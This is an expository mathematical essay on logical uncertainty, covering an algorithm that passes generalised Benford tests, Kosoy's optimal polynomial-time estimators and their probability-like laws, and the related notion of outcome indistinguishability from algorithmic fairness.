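The part of the score that contains F comes from rearranging the inequality for irreducible patterns. It is how large the constant c would have to be for P to remain plausible given the observed frequency. The term K(X) penalises complicated reference classes, which prevents the algorithm from selecting a bad answer on the basis of a class contrived to fit it.

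The algorithm can learn because it returns to old questions with more time. It had to answer question 1,000 within a limit based on T(1,000). When it reaches question 1,000,000, it can spend T(1,000,000) steps on question 1,000, which may be enough to settle it.

The online series *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* gives the program in full and counts its steps. There are about N candidates, fewer than N choices for each of X and Y, and at most N questions to check. That makes about N⁴ combinations, and simulating a program for T(N) steps takes time proportional to T(N) × log T(N). The total running time is therefore proportional to T(N) × N⁴ × log T(N), which is the time limit R(N) in the test.

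### Two competing classes

Suppose that only two programs accept a question. One is 4 bits long and recognises a broad class of sentences, 30% of which are true. The other is 8 bits long and recognises a narrow class that makes up a quarter of the broad one. In the narrow class, 60% of the sentences are true. The table shows the scores, calculated with natural logarithms, as the algorithm settles more questions.

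| Settled questions (broad class / narrow class) | Score of 30% | Score of 60% | Candidates that share the lowest score | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 / 2,500 | 4 | 5.0 | 6% to 54% | 6% |
| 1 million / 250,000 | 11.8 | 8 | 50% to 70% | 50% |
| 100 million / 25 million | 111 | 8 | 59% to 61% | 59% |

In the middle row, the narrow class is strong evidence against 30%. Its frequency of true sentences is 30 points higher, which gives a score of 0.3 × 500 / (8 × 1.59) = 11.8. The broad class would be even stronger evidence against 60%, with a score of 46, if it were also the reference class, but the algorithm can choose the narrow class as the reference class instead. The overlap between the two classes is then the narrow class itself, where 60% of the sentences are true. The only remaining penalty is the 8 bits of the longer program, so 60% beats 30%.

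With only 2,500 settled questions, the narrow class doesn't yet provide enough evidence to justify the longer program, so 30% has the better score. But the algorithm returns 6%, a much worse answer that matches the frequency in neither class. The term K(X) hides small gaps, so many candidates tie, and the algorithm returns the lowest because it tries them in ascending order. More data narrows the range of tied candidates, and the answer approaches 60%.

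### Why the answers converge

The proof that the algorithm passes the generalised test uses two lemmas. Let S be an irreducible pattern with probability p, and let Z be the program that recognises S.

One lemma shows that a good candidate always exists. This candidate uses the multiple of 1/N just below p as its probability and Z to define its reference class. Any test class Y can select only a part of S, and by the definition, the frequency in that part stays close to p. The candidate's score is therefore below a constant C, roughly the length of Z plus the constant c from the definition, however large N becomes.

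The other lemma shows that a candidate eventually fails if it differs from p by at least some fixed amount. Let Z define the test class. To keep the score below C, the reference class must come from a program shorter than C bits. Each such program either stops accepting members of S, and so drops out of the search, or shares infinitely many sentences with S. In those shared sentences the frequency tends to p, so the gap from the candidate persists while Q grows, and the score rises above C. Since there are only finitely many such programs, once N is large enough every one of them has either dropped out or gives a score above C.

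The algorithm returns the candidate with the lowest score, which must be below C. Every candidate that scores below C is eventually as close to p as we like, so the answers converge to p.

### Limits of the guarantee

The result is very general, since the same algorithm works for every irreducible pattern in set theory, which can express almost all of mathematics. But the algorithm would be useless in practice. If T(N) is N², question number 1,000 takes more than 10^19 steps, or over 300 years at a billion steps per second, and at that point the algorithm is still considering only programs shorter than 10 bits. Even a running time polynomial in N is also exponential in the length of the question, because N is the question's position in the list and grows exponentially with its length.

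The algorithm also takes longer to run than the rules it protects against. A class can be irreducible for programs that run in time T(N) and still have a pattern that a program with the longer time limit R(N) could find. The algorithm has enough time to find that pattern, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

The theorem also gives no bound on how long convergence takes, and convergence could be very slow on the original Benford test. Unless there is a shortcut to the digits, settling the hundredth question takes time on the scale of a number written with a hundred arrows, while T(N) is limited to a fixed number of arrows. N would therefore have to be unimaginably large before the algorithm had even a hundred first digits to count.

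The guarantee covers only irreducible patterns in which every sentence can be proved or refuted. The second condition is needed because the count stops at the first unsettled question, so a single undecidable sentence ends it for good. *Benford Test with Gaps* explains that this stopping rule prevents a bias. If the true sentences in a class have short proofs and the false ones have only long refutations, a count of everything settled so far would consist mostly of true sentences.

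The post shows that one natural requirement cannot be met for lists in which some sentences are undecidable, namely that the predictor converge to the share of true sentences among the decidable ones. If a third of the sentences in a list are true, a third false and a third undecidable, the predictor should converge to 1/2. The undecidable sentences can then be changed so that the nth becomes true if the predictor gives probabilities below 3/5 at least n times. If the predictor goes below 3/5 only finitely often, only finitely many sentences change, so it should still converge to 1/2, but it cannot do that without going below 3/5 infinitely often. If it does go below 3/5 infinitely often, all the undecidable sentences become true and it should converge to 2/3, which it cannot do while it keeps falling below 3/5. The post proposes a weaker requirement, which would allow any answer between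 1/3 and 2/3 on the original list, but no algorithm was known to meet it when the post was written.

The algorithm also doesn't ensure that related sentences get consistent probabilities. For a sentence outside any irreducible pattern, it could give 80% to both the sentence and its negation. But Garrabrant and colleagues show that its answers for ψ, "not not ψ", "not not not not ψ" and so on tend to 1 if ψ is provable and to 0 if it is refutable. The longer versions mean the same as ψ but come later in the list, so the algorithm has more time to work on them. If ψ is undecidable, it is unclear whether the answers converge.

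*Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, proposes a condition on the probabilities of logically related sentences. Suppose a fast program lists sets of three sentences, and the axioms prove that exactly one sentence in each set is true. The condition requires the three probabilities to add up to nearly 1 after enough time, even if nobody has yet found the proofs. This makes the probabilities consistent with each other but doesn't require a reasoner to learn frequencies. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published later, combines learning frequencies with coherence in the limit.

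The online post *Optimal predictor schemes pass a Benford test* adapts the definition of an irreducible pattern to the distributional problems that Kosoy uses. It proves that a class is irreducible with frequency α exactly when the constant answer α, suitably rounded, is an optimal prediction for an efficient algorithm. An optimal predictor must therefore give answers close to α on such a class, except on a small share of the questions. Optimality also applies to partly predictable classes, such as the licence plates, where a fast program can rule out some numbers but no single frequency is right for the rest.

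## What is the best estimate that a polynomial-time algorithm can give?

Kosoy answers with a definition based on squared error. Take a distributional problem and write f(x) for the true answer to question x, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if every other polynomial-time estimator Q satisfies

E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε(k)

Here E is the average over questions of size k, and ε(k) is a negligible error that may depend on Q. So no rival can stay noticeably more accurate as k grows. If the answers are numbers, they must lie within fixed bounds, and the estimate is an expected value instead of a probability.

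This is a reasonable notion of probability because it extends ordinary conditional probability. Suppose an estimator is given only the last digit of a number and must estimate the answer to a yes-or-no question about that number. For a number ending in 9, its most accurate estimate is the share of "yes" answers among all numbers ending in 9, which is a conditional probability. Estimating this way for every last digit gives the function of the last digit with the least squared error. The same definition works if we replace "function of the last digit" with "function that a fast algorithm can compute". The estimator is then given the whole question and is limited only by what it can compute in time.

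### Accurate estimates and exact answers

Kosoy takes distributional problems from average-case complexity, a branch of complexity theory with a stricter definition of success. There, an algorithm solves a problem on average if it answers only a negligible share of the questions wrongly. This is equivalent to having negligible squared error. If the squared error is η, rounding each estimate to 0 or 1 gives wrong answers to at most a fraction 4η of the questions, because an estimate that rounds the wrong way is off by at least 1/2.

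An optimal estimator may have a large error, as long as no fast algorithm has a noticeably smaller one. A fast algorithm that solves a problem on average is therefore an optimal estimator for that problem. If one-way functions exist, some problems that no fast algorithm solves on average also have optimal estimators.

The definition also differs from the usual one for an approximation algorithm, which might find a delivery route at most 10% longer than the shortest. A yes-or-no answer can't be nearly correct in this way, so the definition uses the accuracy of a probability instead.

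Optimality does not guarantee a good estimate for any single question. An optimal estimator may give probability 0 to a true claim if it does so rarely enough, because one such mistake adds at most 1 to the total squared error. The penalty would be infinite under the logarithmic score, but Kosoy notes that this score brings other difficulties and does not use it. Estimates below 0 or above 1 are harmless, since replacing them with 0 or 1 respectively can only reduce the error.

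The choice of distribution matters less than the definition suggests, because an optimal estimator P is also optimal on any part of the questions that a fast rule picks out. If Q did noticeably better than P on such a part, an algorithm could use Q there and P on the rest, and it would beat P overall. The permitted error does grow as the part shrinks, so it is ten times as large on a part that contains a tenth of the questions. Kosoy proves a similar result for distributions that give some questions more weight than others, as long as a fast algorithm can compute the weights.

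### Errors without a pattern

It is hard to check a definition that compares P with every possible rival. An almost equivalent test looks only at the errors of P. For every polynomial-time function S with bounded values, the average

d = E[(P(x) − f(x)) × S(x)]

must be negligible. S may use the estimate P(x) as well as the question. We can think of S as an attempt to find a pattern in the errors, and of d as the correlation between the errors and that pattern. If S is 1 for every question, the test requires the average estimate to match the overall frequency of "yes". If S is 1 on the questions in some class and 0 elsewhere, it checks the same thing within that class.

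Kosoy takes the test from geometry. The point on a floor nearest to a lamp is directly below the lamp, and the line from that point to the lamp is at right angles to every direction along the floor. The efficiently computable functions correspond to the floor, f to the lamp, and P to the nearest point. Two functions are at right angles, or orthogonal, when the average of their product is 0.

To see why an optimal estimator passes, suppose its errors have correlation d with some S whose values lie between −1 and 1. We can try to correct P by subtracting a multiple t of S:

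E[(P − tS − f)²] = E[(P − f)²] − 2td + t² × E[S²]

Since E[S²] is at most 1, choosing t = d reduces the squared error by at least 2d² − d² = d². But P − dS is also an efficient estimator, so its squared error can be at most ε lower than P's. Therefore d² ≤ ε, so |d| ≤ √ε.

For example, suppose an estimator assigns a probability of 50% to every "yes", while a fast rule divides the questions into two halves, one with 60% "yes" answers and the other with 40%. Let S be 1 on the half with 60% and −1 on the other half. The correlation d is then −0.1. Subtracting d × S changes the estimates to 60% and 40%, and the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.24, a drop of 0.01, or d².

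This argument has a gap because the corrected estimator needs the value of d, which may vary with k in a way that no program can compute. Kosoy supplies a rough value, t, as advice. If t has the same sign as d and its size is a power of two between |d|/2 and |d|, the error still falls by at least three quarters of d². The advice needs to contain only the sign and the exponent, which take about six bits for a correlation of one in a million.

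For negligible errors, the argument works even without advice. Suppose that, for some fixed c, the size of d were at least 1/k^c for infinitely many k. One of the two fixed corrections, t = 1/k^c or t = −1/k^c, would then have the right sign infinitely often and would reduce the error by at least 1/k^(2c) each time, so P would not be optimal. The square root doesn't weaken the result in this case, because the square root of a negligible function is also negligible. It does weaken the result under coarser standards. If other algorithms may have error up to 1/k lower than P's, the argument only limits the correlation to about 1/√k.

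In the other direction nothing is lost. For any rival Q,

E[(P − f)²] = E[(Q − f)²] − E[(P − Q)²] + 2E[(P − f)(P − Q)]

The difference P − Q is efficiently computable, so we can use it as S. If P passes the test, the last term is negligible and P is optimal. We can therefore think of optimal estimators as those whose errors show no pattern that a fast algorithm can detect.

### A hidden bit with even odds

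A proof of optimality has to rule out every better fast algorithm, so Kosoy's example assumes there is a one-way function that never gives two inputs the same value. The simplest case is a one-way permutation, which rearranges the strings of k bits.

Each question consists of g(x) and y, where g is the permutation and x and y are random strings of k bits each. The answer is the inner product of x and y, which is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s in the positions where y has a 1, and 0 otherwise. For example, if x is 1011 and y is 0110, then y has 1s in the middle two positions, where the bits of x are 0 and 1, so the answer is 1.

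The question determines the answer, because only one x is compatible with g(x). Anyone with unlimited time could find x by trying all 2^k strings. But Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guess the answer with probability noticeably above 1/2. Cryptographers call such an answer a hard-core bit.

Given g(x) and y = 1000…0, a perfect guesser would return the first bit of x. Given y = 0100…0, it would return the second bit, so k such queries would recover all of x, which is impossible if g is one-way. Goldreich and Levin showed how to recover x even from a guesser with a slight advantage. The string y is necessary because a one-way function may reveal some bits of its input. For example, a function that copies the first half of x and scrambles the second half can still be one-way.

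The constant estimate 1/2 has a squared error of exactly 1/4 on these questions. Suppose an efficient estimator Q did better, with an error of 1/4 − δ. We could turn Q into a guesser that says 1 with probability Q and 0 otherwise. Its chance of being wrong on a question is the distance between Q and the answer. The average distance is at most the square root of the average squared distance, so

chance of a wrong guess ≤ √(1/4 − δ) ≤ 1/2 − δ

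With a squared error of 0.24, for example, the guesser would be right at least 51% of the time. By the theorem, δ must be negligible, so 1/2 is an optimal estimate.

An optimal estimator does the reverse of a pseudorandom generator. The generator is a deterministic program whose output no fast algorithm can distinguish from coin flips. The estimator starts with a deterministic process and calculates the probabilities that a fast algorithm should assign to the outcomes of that process.

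### Which laws of probability still hold

Optimal estimates can serve as probabilities only if they behave like probabilities. Kosoy proves versions of several familiar laws of probability, most of them directly from the orthogonality test. These versions hold with small average errors, and some need further conditions.

An optimal estimator is nearly calibrated, because otherwise relabelling its outputs would reduce its error. Suppose the estimates between a and b make up a share α of the total and are too high by d on average. Lowering them all by d would reduce the overall squared error by α × d². Because the estimator is optimal, this reduction can be at most ε, so the bias d is at most √(ε/α). This limit is looser for smaller groups. If ε is one in a million and the group contains 1% of the questions, the frequency of "yes" lies within one percentage point of the range from a to b. For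 a group with one question in ten thousand, the margin is ten points. The bound is uninformative for groups much rarer than that. In general, the proof also requires enough advice to specify the correction.

Optimal estimates are additive. If two claims exclude each other, the sum of their optimal estimates is an optimal estimate for the claim that one or the other is true. The errors also add, so if neither has a detectable pattern, their sum doesn't either. Both estimators must be optimal for the same distribution of questions.

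Kosoy proves that two natural ways to estimate the conditional probability of L given M agree. One is to divide the estimate for "L and M" by the estimate for M. The other is to restrict the distribution to questions for which M is true and look for an optimal estimator there. This needs a proof because the two estimates could in principle disagree, whereas ordinary probability theory usually defines conditional probability as the ratio.

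The easiest part to follow is the proof that multiplying works. Let P_M be the estimate for M, let R be the estimate for L under the promise, and write M and L for the truth values. The error of the product is then

P_M × R − M × L = (P_M − M) × R + M × (R − L)

A pattern in (P_M − M) × R would also be a pattern in the errors of P_M, because R is efficiently computable. A pattern in M × (R − L) would be a pattern in the errors of R on questions for which M is true. Both are impossible, so the product P_M × R is optimal for "L and M".

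This requires that M not be too rare. If M is true for a share of 1/k² of the questions, an error that is negligible overall is also negligible among those questions. But if the share is 2^(−k), an estimator could be wrong about all of them without noticeably changing its total error. When the estimate for M is close to 0, the ratio can also fall far outside the range of possible answers, so Kosoy cuts it off at the largest and smallest values the answer can have.

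In ordinary probability theory, we can multiply the probabilities of two independent events to get the probability that both happen. Two mathematical facts cannot be independent in the usual sense, because nothing about them varies. Instead, we require that learning one answer gives a fast algorithm no usable information about the other.

Kosoy does not define this in general, but describes a situation in which it clearly holds. Suppose the answer f₁ depends on only one part of the question. Suppose also that a fast algorithm, given that part, can generate random complete questions that contain it, each with an estimate of the other answer, f₂, that is correct on average. Learning the real f₂ then doesn't help estimate f₁, because a fast algorithm could already have produced equally informative examples. Under these conditions, the product of the optimal estimates of f₁ and f₂ is an optimal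 estimate of f₁f₂.

Two separately generated hidden bits meet the condition. Given the question about one bit, we can draw a fresh x and y for the other and compute its answer before publishing g(x). The optimal estimate of the probability that both bits are 1 is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

The proof shows why the condition is necessary. The error of the product is

P₁P₂ − f₁f₂ = P₁ × (P₂ − f₂) + f₂ × (P₁ − f₁)

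Since P₁ is efficiently computable, the errors of P₂ have no detectable correlation with it. But f₂ is not efficiently computable in general, so the errors of P₁ could have a pattern that involves f₂. The generated examples rule this out, because a test can replace the real question with a generated one that has the same f₁ and an answer f₂ that the test can use.

The same rule shows how uncertainty accumulates. Suppose the optimal estimate for "yes" is 75% on each of ten independent questions, and we want the probability that the number of "no" answers is even. Write +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no". Each answer then has an expected value of 0.5, and the product of all ten has an expected value of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. The best estimate for "even" is therefore about 50.05%. Kosoy cites Yao's XOR lemma, an older result of this kind, as a sign that complexity theorists already knew that hardness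 often behaves like missing information.

### Can two optimal estimators disagree?

If two optimal estimators could give very different answers, we could not speak of "the" probability of a claim. Kosoy proves that they nearly always agree. A short calculation shows why. Let P and Q be optimal and consider the estimator that returns the average of their answers. Its squared error is

½ × (error of P) + ½ × (error of Q) − ¼ × E[(P − Q)²]

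If P and Q often disagreed, their average would be noticeably more accurate than at least one of them, so they could not both be optimal. If no estimator beats P or Q by more than ε, then E[(P − Q)²] is at most 4ε.

They may still disagree completely about a particular question. If the average squared difference between their estimates is one in a million, the estimates can differ by more than one percentage point on at most 1% of the questions. But any particular question, such as the one about the number on the licence plate, may be one of the exceptions. The probability of a claim is well defined only for typical questions from a given distribution.

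This seems to rule out conditional probabilities when the condition is false. An estimator for L under the promise that M is true is optimal on questions where M holds, and its answers to other questions shouldn't matter. In logic, anything follows from a false assumption, so asking what would be true if M were true makes little sense once M is known to be false.

Kosoy shows that the answers are nevertheless well defined if M is hard enough to refute. Take a question with a hidden bit b, and add a second bit c that everyone can see. Let M be the claim that b is 1, and L the claim that b and c are different. Under the promise that b is 1, L is true exactly when c is 0. The ratio gives the same result:

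| Visible bit c | Estimate for M | Estimate for "L and M" | Estimate for L given M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Now suppose that b is 0. The conditional estimates are the same, because the estimator cannot detect that the promise is false. They correctly describe what would be true if b were 1, even though L actually has the opposite truth value.

The general proof uses the same idea. Let P and Q be two optimal estimators for L under the promise. They nearly agree on the questions for which M is true. A fast algorithm can compute the size of their disagreement, so that size cannot correlate noticeably with the errors in the estimate for M. If that estimate is 1/2 everywhere, as in the example, the average disagreement is about the same whether M is true or false, so P and Q also nearly agree when M is false. The result requires a lower limit on the estimate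 for M, and the guarantee weakens as that limit falls towards 0.

When a condition is easy to refute, estimators that are optimal under it can give arbitrary answers on inputs where it is false. For example, two estimators that are optimal under the promise "the number is even" can give any answers for odd numbers.

Such probabilities interest decision theorists because someone choosing between options has to consider what would happen under each, including the ones they will reject. If the choice follows from facts that are already settled, asking what would happen under a rejected option means asking about a false condition. Kosoy's theorem suggests that these questions have definite answers as long as the chooser cannot predict the choice, but it does not support that conclusion when the choice is easy to predict.

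### Combinations of claims

An estimator for single claims does not determine how probable their combinations are. The hidden bits show this clearly. Let b and b′ be hidden bits from two separately generated questions:

| Claims | Estimate for each claim | Estimate for both together |
|---|---|---|
| "b is 1" and "b is 1" | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| "b is 1" and "b is 0" | 1/2 | 0 |
| "b is 1" and "b′ is 1" | 1/2 | 1/4 |

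No formula can give three different results for the same pair of numbers. The results differ because the claims are related differently in each case, and an estimator that receives one claim at a time has no information about how they are related.

The obvious solution is to treat combinations such as "A and B" as questions too, and to look for an optimal estimator for the larger class. Its estimates for "A and B" and "A and not B" should then add up to roughly its estimate for A, because their sum is also an optimal estimate for A (by additivity), and two optimal estimates for the same question differ only slightly on average (by uniqueness).

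This works only if the distribution of questions meets two conditions. Claims of all three forms must be common enough in the larger class, because mistakes on rare claims barely affect an estimator's overall error. A fast algorithm must also be able to take one of the claims and randomly generate the rest of the combination with the right frequencies. Otherwise, an estimator that is optimal for the larger class may not be optimal for A in the setting where the combination came up.

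In some classes of questions, combining two questions gives another question in the same class. Suppose each question asks whether some choice of truth values for the variables makes a logical formula true. We can rename the variables so that two formulas share none, then join the formulas with "and". The joined formula has a solution exactly when both originals do, so its estimate can serve as the probability that both answers are "yes". We can then use the rules of probability to estimate other combinations. For "or", we add the two separate estimates and subtract the joint one. We still have to prove that joining a formula to a renamed copy of itself leaves the estimate almost unchanged, and that proof needs similar conditions on the distribution.

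Even at its best, this approach gives a weaker property than coherence. The probabilities of related claims are consistent on average over a class, but the estimates for a particular claim and its negation may not add up to 1.

### Outcomes that no efficient test can tell apart

Computer scientists working on algorithmic fairness arrived at a closely related idea from a different direction. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask what it means to tell a patient that the chance of surviving for five years is 70%, when that patient will only live through those years once. Their answer treats the predictor as a model that generates outcomes. For each patient we toss a coin weighted by the prediction, and record the result as a simulated outcome. The predictor passes if no test from a chosen class can tell simulated outcomes from real ones. For every test A in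 the class,

|Pr[A accepts (x, real outcome)] − Pr[A accepts (x, simulated outcome)]| ≤ ε

The real outcomes need not be random. Dwork and colleagues consider a population in which half the outcomes are certain to be 1 and the other half certain to be 0, but no efficient observer can tell which are which. Predicting 1/2 for everyone then passes every efficient test, as with the hidden bit.

A little algebra shows how close this is to Kosoy's orthogonality test. Let S(x) be the difference between A's chance of accepting x with outcome 1 and its chance of accepting x with outcome 0. The gap between real and simulated outcomes is then exactly the size of

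E[(P(x) − f(x)) × S(x)]

Every S with values between −1 and 1 also comes from some test. Given x, the test accepts outcome 1 with probability S(x) if S(x) is positive, accepts outcome 0 with probability −S(x) if S(x) is negative, and otherwise rejects. So, for the same predictor and matching classes of tests, the errors have no detectable pattern exactly when no test can tell the outcomes apart. Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, similarly treat tests and predictors as vectors in a single space with an inner product.

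Hu and colleagues also compare the largest gap that any test achieves with the average distance between the predictions and the true probabilities. The gap never exceeds that distance, and the two are equal if the class contains every possible test. For the hidden bit, a test with unlimited time could compute the answer and accept whenever the outcome matched it. It would accept every real outcome but only half of the simulated ones, so the gap would be 1/2, which is also the average distance. With only efficient tests, the gap falls to almost zero.

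### How much the tests may see

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access, which they illustrate with a medical board that audits a predictor:

- **No access:** the board sees only patients' files and their outcomes.
- **Sample access:** it also sees the prediction for each of those patients.
- **Oracle access:** it may ask for predictions about other patients, including invented ones.
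- **Code access:** it may read the program.

At the lowest level, the condition is closely related to multi-accuracy, which requires the average prediction to match the frequency of the outcome in each of a collection of groups. This can be a weak requirement. Suppose half of all outcomes are 1, and the only test checks their overall frequency. A predictor that always predicts the opposite of the outcome would pass, although its squared error is as large as possible. A test that also takes the predictions as input can catch this by checking whether they match the outcomes.

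Sample access corresponds to multi-calibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group. It also limits squared error. The formula that compares P with a rival Q uses the test P − Q. A test with sample access already has P(x), so it only needs to compute Q(x). If the class contains this test, the squared error of P can exceed that of Q by at most 2ε. A predictor that passes is therefore nearly as accurate as any rival simple enough for the tests to compute, though a more complex rival may be more accurate.

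The choice of tests can also reflect which mistakes matter. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to recognise obstructions. With limited data, an overall error of 1% may be the best achievable, but that 1% could include most cases of a pedestrian in the road. Tests for large obstructions would detect this failure, even if they ignored mistakes about leaves and plastic bags. A predictor that passes those tests could then be the better choice, even with a larger average error. Kosoy's definition doesn't select tests in this way, because an optimal estimator has to withstand every efficient test.

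### The size of the predictor

The two theories differ mainly in how powerful the predictor may be compared with the tests. Dwork and colleagues measure the power of both by the number of gates in a circuit. If each test has at most s gates and the permitted gap is ε, there is always a predictor with about s/ε² gates that passes all the tests at the two lower levels, however complicated the real outcomes are. For tests of 10,000 gates and a gap of 1%, that is 100 million gates, up to a constant factor. The tests are too small to run such a predictor.

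The construction produces a much larger circuit when tests can query the predictor freely. For tests that make up to q queries, the circuit has size s × q^(O(1/ε²)), so halving the permitted gap ε roughly quadruples the exponent. Under plausible assumptions in complexity theory, Dwork and colleagues prove that no construction for the two upper levels can keep the size polynomial in both s and 1/ε. They conclude that auditors should be able to query a risk-prediction program instead of relying on its past predictions, because that access allows stricter tests.

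An optimal polynomial-time estimator cannot rely on being larger than its tests, because it has a fixed running time, such as k³ steps, and must withstand tests that take k⁴ steps, k⁵ steps and so on. The permitted gap ε is also negligible, so a circuit of size s/ε² would grow faster than any polynomial and would not count as efficient. Kosoy's definition alone therefore does not guarantee that any estimator meets it, whereas Dwork and colleagues can guarantee a predictor for every population. The four levels of access also make no difference here, because a polynomial-time test can contain a copy of the estimator's program, with the same advice if there is any, and has time to run it on any question.

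## When does a best efficient estimator exist?

An optimal estimator may not exist, because it must do at least as well as every polynomial-time estimator, including those that take more time than it does. Suppose the lowest squared error achievable in k^c steps on questions of size k were 1/(4c). The error would be 0.083 for k³ steps, 0.063 for k⁴ and 0.05 for k⁵. Every polynomial-time algorithm would then be less accurate than some algorithm with a larger exponent, so the problem would have no optimal estimator.

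The bettor with the licence plate is in a similar position, since each extra minute allows a few more divisions and changes the estimate. Kosoy concludes that the probability should depend on the time available. The plate doesn't strictly fit the theory, because a polynomial-time algorithm can test whether a number is prime. It would fit if "efficient" meant something narrower, such as very fast computation on many processors at once.

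### A budget for each estimate

Kosoy therefore adds a second parameter, a budget t. The estimator receives k, t and the question x, and its running time must be polynomial in both k and t. An estimator P is optimal if every rival Q with the same kind of running time satisfies

E[(P(k, t, x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(k, t, x) − f(x))²] + ε(k, t)

The budget alone doesn't remove the difficulty, because P might take t³ steps while Q takes t⁴. What helps is a more tolerant rule about which errors ε count as small. They no longer have to be negligible. Instead, there must be a constant M and a polynomial p such that, for every k,

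Σ ε(k, t) / (t × log t) ≤ M × log log p(k)

The sum runs over all budgets from 2 upwards, with logarithms to base 2. The weights 1/(t × log t) add up roughly in proportion to log log t, so the rule limits the total of ε along a log-log scale. Squaring the budget is one step on this scale, whether from a thousand to a million or from a million to a trillion.

This helps because a rival that takes t² steps has a noticeable lead only on a limited part of the scale. For yes-or-no questions of a fixed size k, the lowest error that any algorithm achieves within a given budget is never above 0.25, because always answering 1/2 gives an error of 0.25. If we keep squaring the budget, the lowest error can therefore fall by 0.01 or more at most 25 times, however hard the questions are. Every other squaring lowers it by less than 0.01.

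The rival's running time may also grow with k. Suppose it takes (k × t)^c steps, which is at most t^a for budgets t of at least 2, where a = c × (1 + log k). Raising a budget to the power a moves it by log a along the scale, so the rival's total lead is at most 0.25 × log a. Since a is the logarithm of (2k)^c, a polynomial in k, this total has the form that the rule permits.

An error of 1/log t counts as small, although it is still 5% at a budget of a million, but an error of 1/log log t does not, because it falls so slowly that the sum is infinite. P can also be much worse than a rival at some budgets, as long as those budgets don't cover too much of the scale.

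### Questions that count as known

The tolerance has a drawback, because the log-log scale places very different running times close together. An algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time if, for some fixed m, it takes at most about 2^((log k)^m) steps. One such running time is k^(log k), which outgrows every polynomial. For k = 1,000 it is about 8 × 10²⁹ steps, or 25 trillion years at a billion steps per second. Yet its position on the log-log scale is 2 × log log k, only twice that of k itself.

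Suppose some algorithm answers the questions exactly in k^(log k) steps. An estimator can then answer 1/2 at every smaller budget and use that algorithm at every larger one. Its errors add up to roughly 0.25 × 2 × log log k, which the rule permits, even compared with a rival that is always right. Kosoy proves that this holds for quasi-polynomial time in general, so any question solvable in that time counts as fully known. The argument does not extend to exponential time, because a budget of 2^k is at log k on the scale, and log k outgrows every multiple of log log k.

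The two standards can therefore give different best estimates for a hidden bit. If some algorithm inverts the one-way function in k^(log k) steps, the best estimate is still 1/2 under the negligible standard, but the bit counts as known under the averaged standard.

### Why a little advice is always enough

Kosoy proves that, under the averaged standard, every distributional problem has an optimal estimator if algorithms may use about log t bits of advice. The advice may depend on both the budget and the size of the question.

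For questions of size k, the advice is the program with the lowest average squared error among all programs of at most log t bits, each run for t steps. The estimator runs this program for t steps on the question it receives. If the output lies outside the range of possible answers, the estimator moves the output to the nearest end of the range. The online post *predictor schemes with logarithmic advice* has an earlier version of this construction.

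A rival Q may need more than t steps, or a program longer than log t bits. But at some larger budget, polynomial in k and t, Q's program and its advice together fit within the length limit and have time to finish. From that budget on, they are among the candidates, so P is at least as accurate as Q was at budget t. For the same reason, P at these larger budgets is at least as accurate as P was at t. Since P's error can fall only so far in total, its error at t differs from an average of its errors at the larger budgets only by an ε that counts as small under the log-log rule. P is therefore nearly as accurate as Q at the same budget.

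The proof works even for questions no algorithm can answer, such as which k-bit programs eventually halt. In that case, no algorithm can compute the advice either. Once log t is somewhat larger than 2^k, a table of all the right answers for size k fits within the length limit, so the best candidate makes no mistakes. An algorithm that could compute the advice for every budget could therefore be used to decide which programs halt.

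For questions that an algorithm can answer, the advice is computable, but finding it may take a lot of computation because it can require testing about 2t programs on 2^k questions. Kosoy calls the resulting estimators semi-realistic because they run quickly once they have the advice.

### Learning from generated examples

Another theorem shows that most of the advice is unnecessary for samplable problems, for which a fast algorithm can generate random questions together with answers that are correct on average. Kosoy compares this to an exam, where the examiner knows the answers without being any better than the students at solving the questions. For instance, someone who picks two large primes and publishes their product knows whether the smaller prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. The hidden bit is samplable for the same reason.

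The generator's answers can be noisy. If the true answer to a question is 0.3, the generator may output 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Any fast program that outputs a question together with a number between 0 and 1 defines a samplable problem, in which the true answer to a question is the average of the numbers the program outputs with it.

Generating the questions alone is not enough. We can easily write down random logical formulas without knowing whether any choice of truth values makes them true. If we instead choose the truth values first and build a formula that they make true, every answer will be "yes", and the formulas might not be typical.

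For a yes-or-no question and a budget t, let l be log t, rounded down. The estimator does the following:

1. It generates 2l² solved examples of the same size as the question.
2. It runs every program of up to l bits on every example for t steps.
3. It selects the program with the lowest average squared error on the examples.
4. It runs that program for t steps on the new question and outputs the result, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

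The table shows the work involved, apart from generating the examples. The last column assumes a billion steps per second.

| Budget t | Longest program | Programs | Examples | Total steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9 bits | 1,023 | 162 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 0.2 seconds |
| 1 million | 19 bits | 1,048,575 | 722 | 7.6 × 10¹⁴ | 9 days |
| 1 billion | 29 bits | 1.07 billion | 1,682 | 1.8 × 10²¹ | 57,000 years |

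The total grows roughly like t² × (log t)², so the estimator runs in polynomial time. It is useless in practice, because nineteen bits are less than three characters of ordinary text, and searching all programs of up to 100 bits would take more than 10⁶⁴ steps.

Noise in the examples doesn't affect which program is best. Let h be a program's estimate, f the true answer and a the reported one. Since a equals f on average for each question,

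E[(h − a)²] = E[(h − f)²] + E[(f − a)²]

The last term is the same for every program. In the example with a true answer of 0.3, it adds 0.21 to every program's expected score on that question.

The examples must also be numerous enough that a bad program is unlikely to look good by luck. With 2l² examples, the chance that a given program's measured error is off by more than 1/√l is below e^(−l). There are fewer than 2^(l+1) programs, and e is greater than 2, so the chance that any program's measured error is off by that much tends to 0 as l grows. If none is, the selected program's error is at most 2/√l higher than the best program's.

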